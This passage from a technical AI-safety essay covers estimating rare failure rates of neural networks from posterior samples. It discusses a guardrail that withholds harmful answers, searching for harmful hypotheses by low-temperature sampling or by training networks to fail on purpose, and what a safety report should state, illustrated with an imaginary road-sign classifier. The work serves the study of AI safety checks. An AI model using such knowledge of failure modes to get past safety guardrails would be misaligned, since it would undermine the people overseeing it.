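*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that returns to the posterior average. Its guardrail withholds an answer if harm is predicted to be too much more likely with the answer than if the system stays silent. This should avoid false alarms about harm that would be just as likely anyway. But the paper measures safety by the posterior's predictions rather than by what is true, and leaves open whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

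### Finding the harmful hypothesis

When chains get stuck, the worst plausible failure rate has a clear advantage over an average because the user only needs to know a mode's share of the posterior well enough to tell whether it is above the cut-off. In the earlier example, the failing mode had 0.1% of the posterior, but one of the ten chains landed in it, which made the average a hundred times too high. The worst plausible failure rate, one in ten, would still be right if the mode's true share and the 10% suggested by the chains were both above the cut-off.

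But a sampler still has to find the mode, and 99% of the time none of the ten chains does. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a sampler needs about 300,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of seeing a group that just meets it. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The rule does not need networks to be sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, so the user can target harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature to concentrate on theories that are both plausible and alarming. One could also train a network to fail on purpose while still fitting the training data, as Scherlis and Belrose did with an image classifier. This will often succeed with a flexible network, so finding a harmful network proves little until the user has estimated the posterior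 share of networks like it. If the user counts every harmful network as plausible, the rule will block nearly everything. The estimate can be rough, but for large networks its error may span thousands of orders of magnitude.

### What a report should state

A reader cannot judge any of these figures without knowing how the developer obtained them. The table shows what a report should include, with entries for an imaginary road-sign classifier.

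| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and input distribution | Reads a stop sign as another sign; photographs of stop signs taken by day in one city |
| Prior and temperature | Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for every weight; temperature 1 |
| Sampler | HMC with full-batch gradients and an accept-or-reject test |
| Chains | Three from random starting points, 240 networks kept from each |
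| Effective sample size for the failure quantity | 72, based on the log probability of the wrong label, because no sampled network had a failure rate above one in a million |
| Zero-failure bound | At 95% confidence, at most 4.1% of the posterior has a failure rate above one in a million |
| Known-answer tests | Found a planted failing mode with 0.1% of the probability at a distance of 6 standard deviations, but not at 10 |
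| Tests of the network in use | 10,000 new photographs from the same distribution, no failures |

The input distribution should be specified precisely enough for someone else to sample from it. UK AISI's definition of low-probability estimation includes a formally specified distribution. Known-answer tests matter because checking a sampler on the real posterior is hard. UK AISI lists a similar open problem for GFlowNets, networks trained to sample from a target distribution. Nobody knows an efficient way to measure how well they match a target that is hard to sample from directly. For methods that search for rare inputs, Wu and Hilton's benchmark can serve as the known-answer test.

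The developer of the road-sign classifier could report an average failure rate of at most about 4.1% before testing the network in use, or at most 2.5 in a million after the 10,000 passes. Both figures rely on the 4.1% from the zero-failure bound, which depends on an effective sample size that may be too high for how often the chains moved in and out of a failing mode. If the chains had missed a mode with half of the posterior, the same 10,000 passes would support only an average failure rate of at most about 29 in a million.
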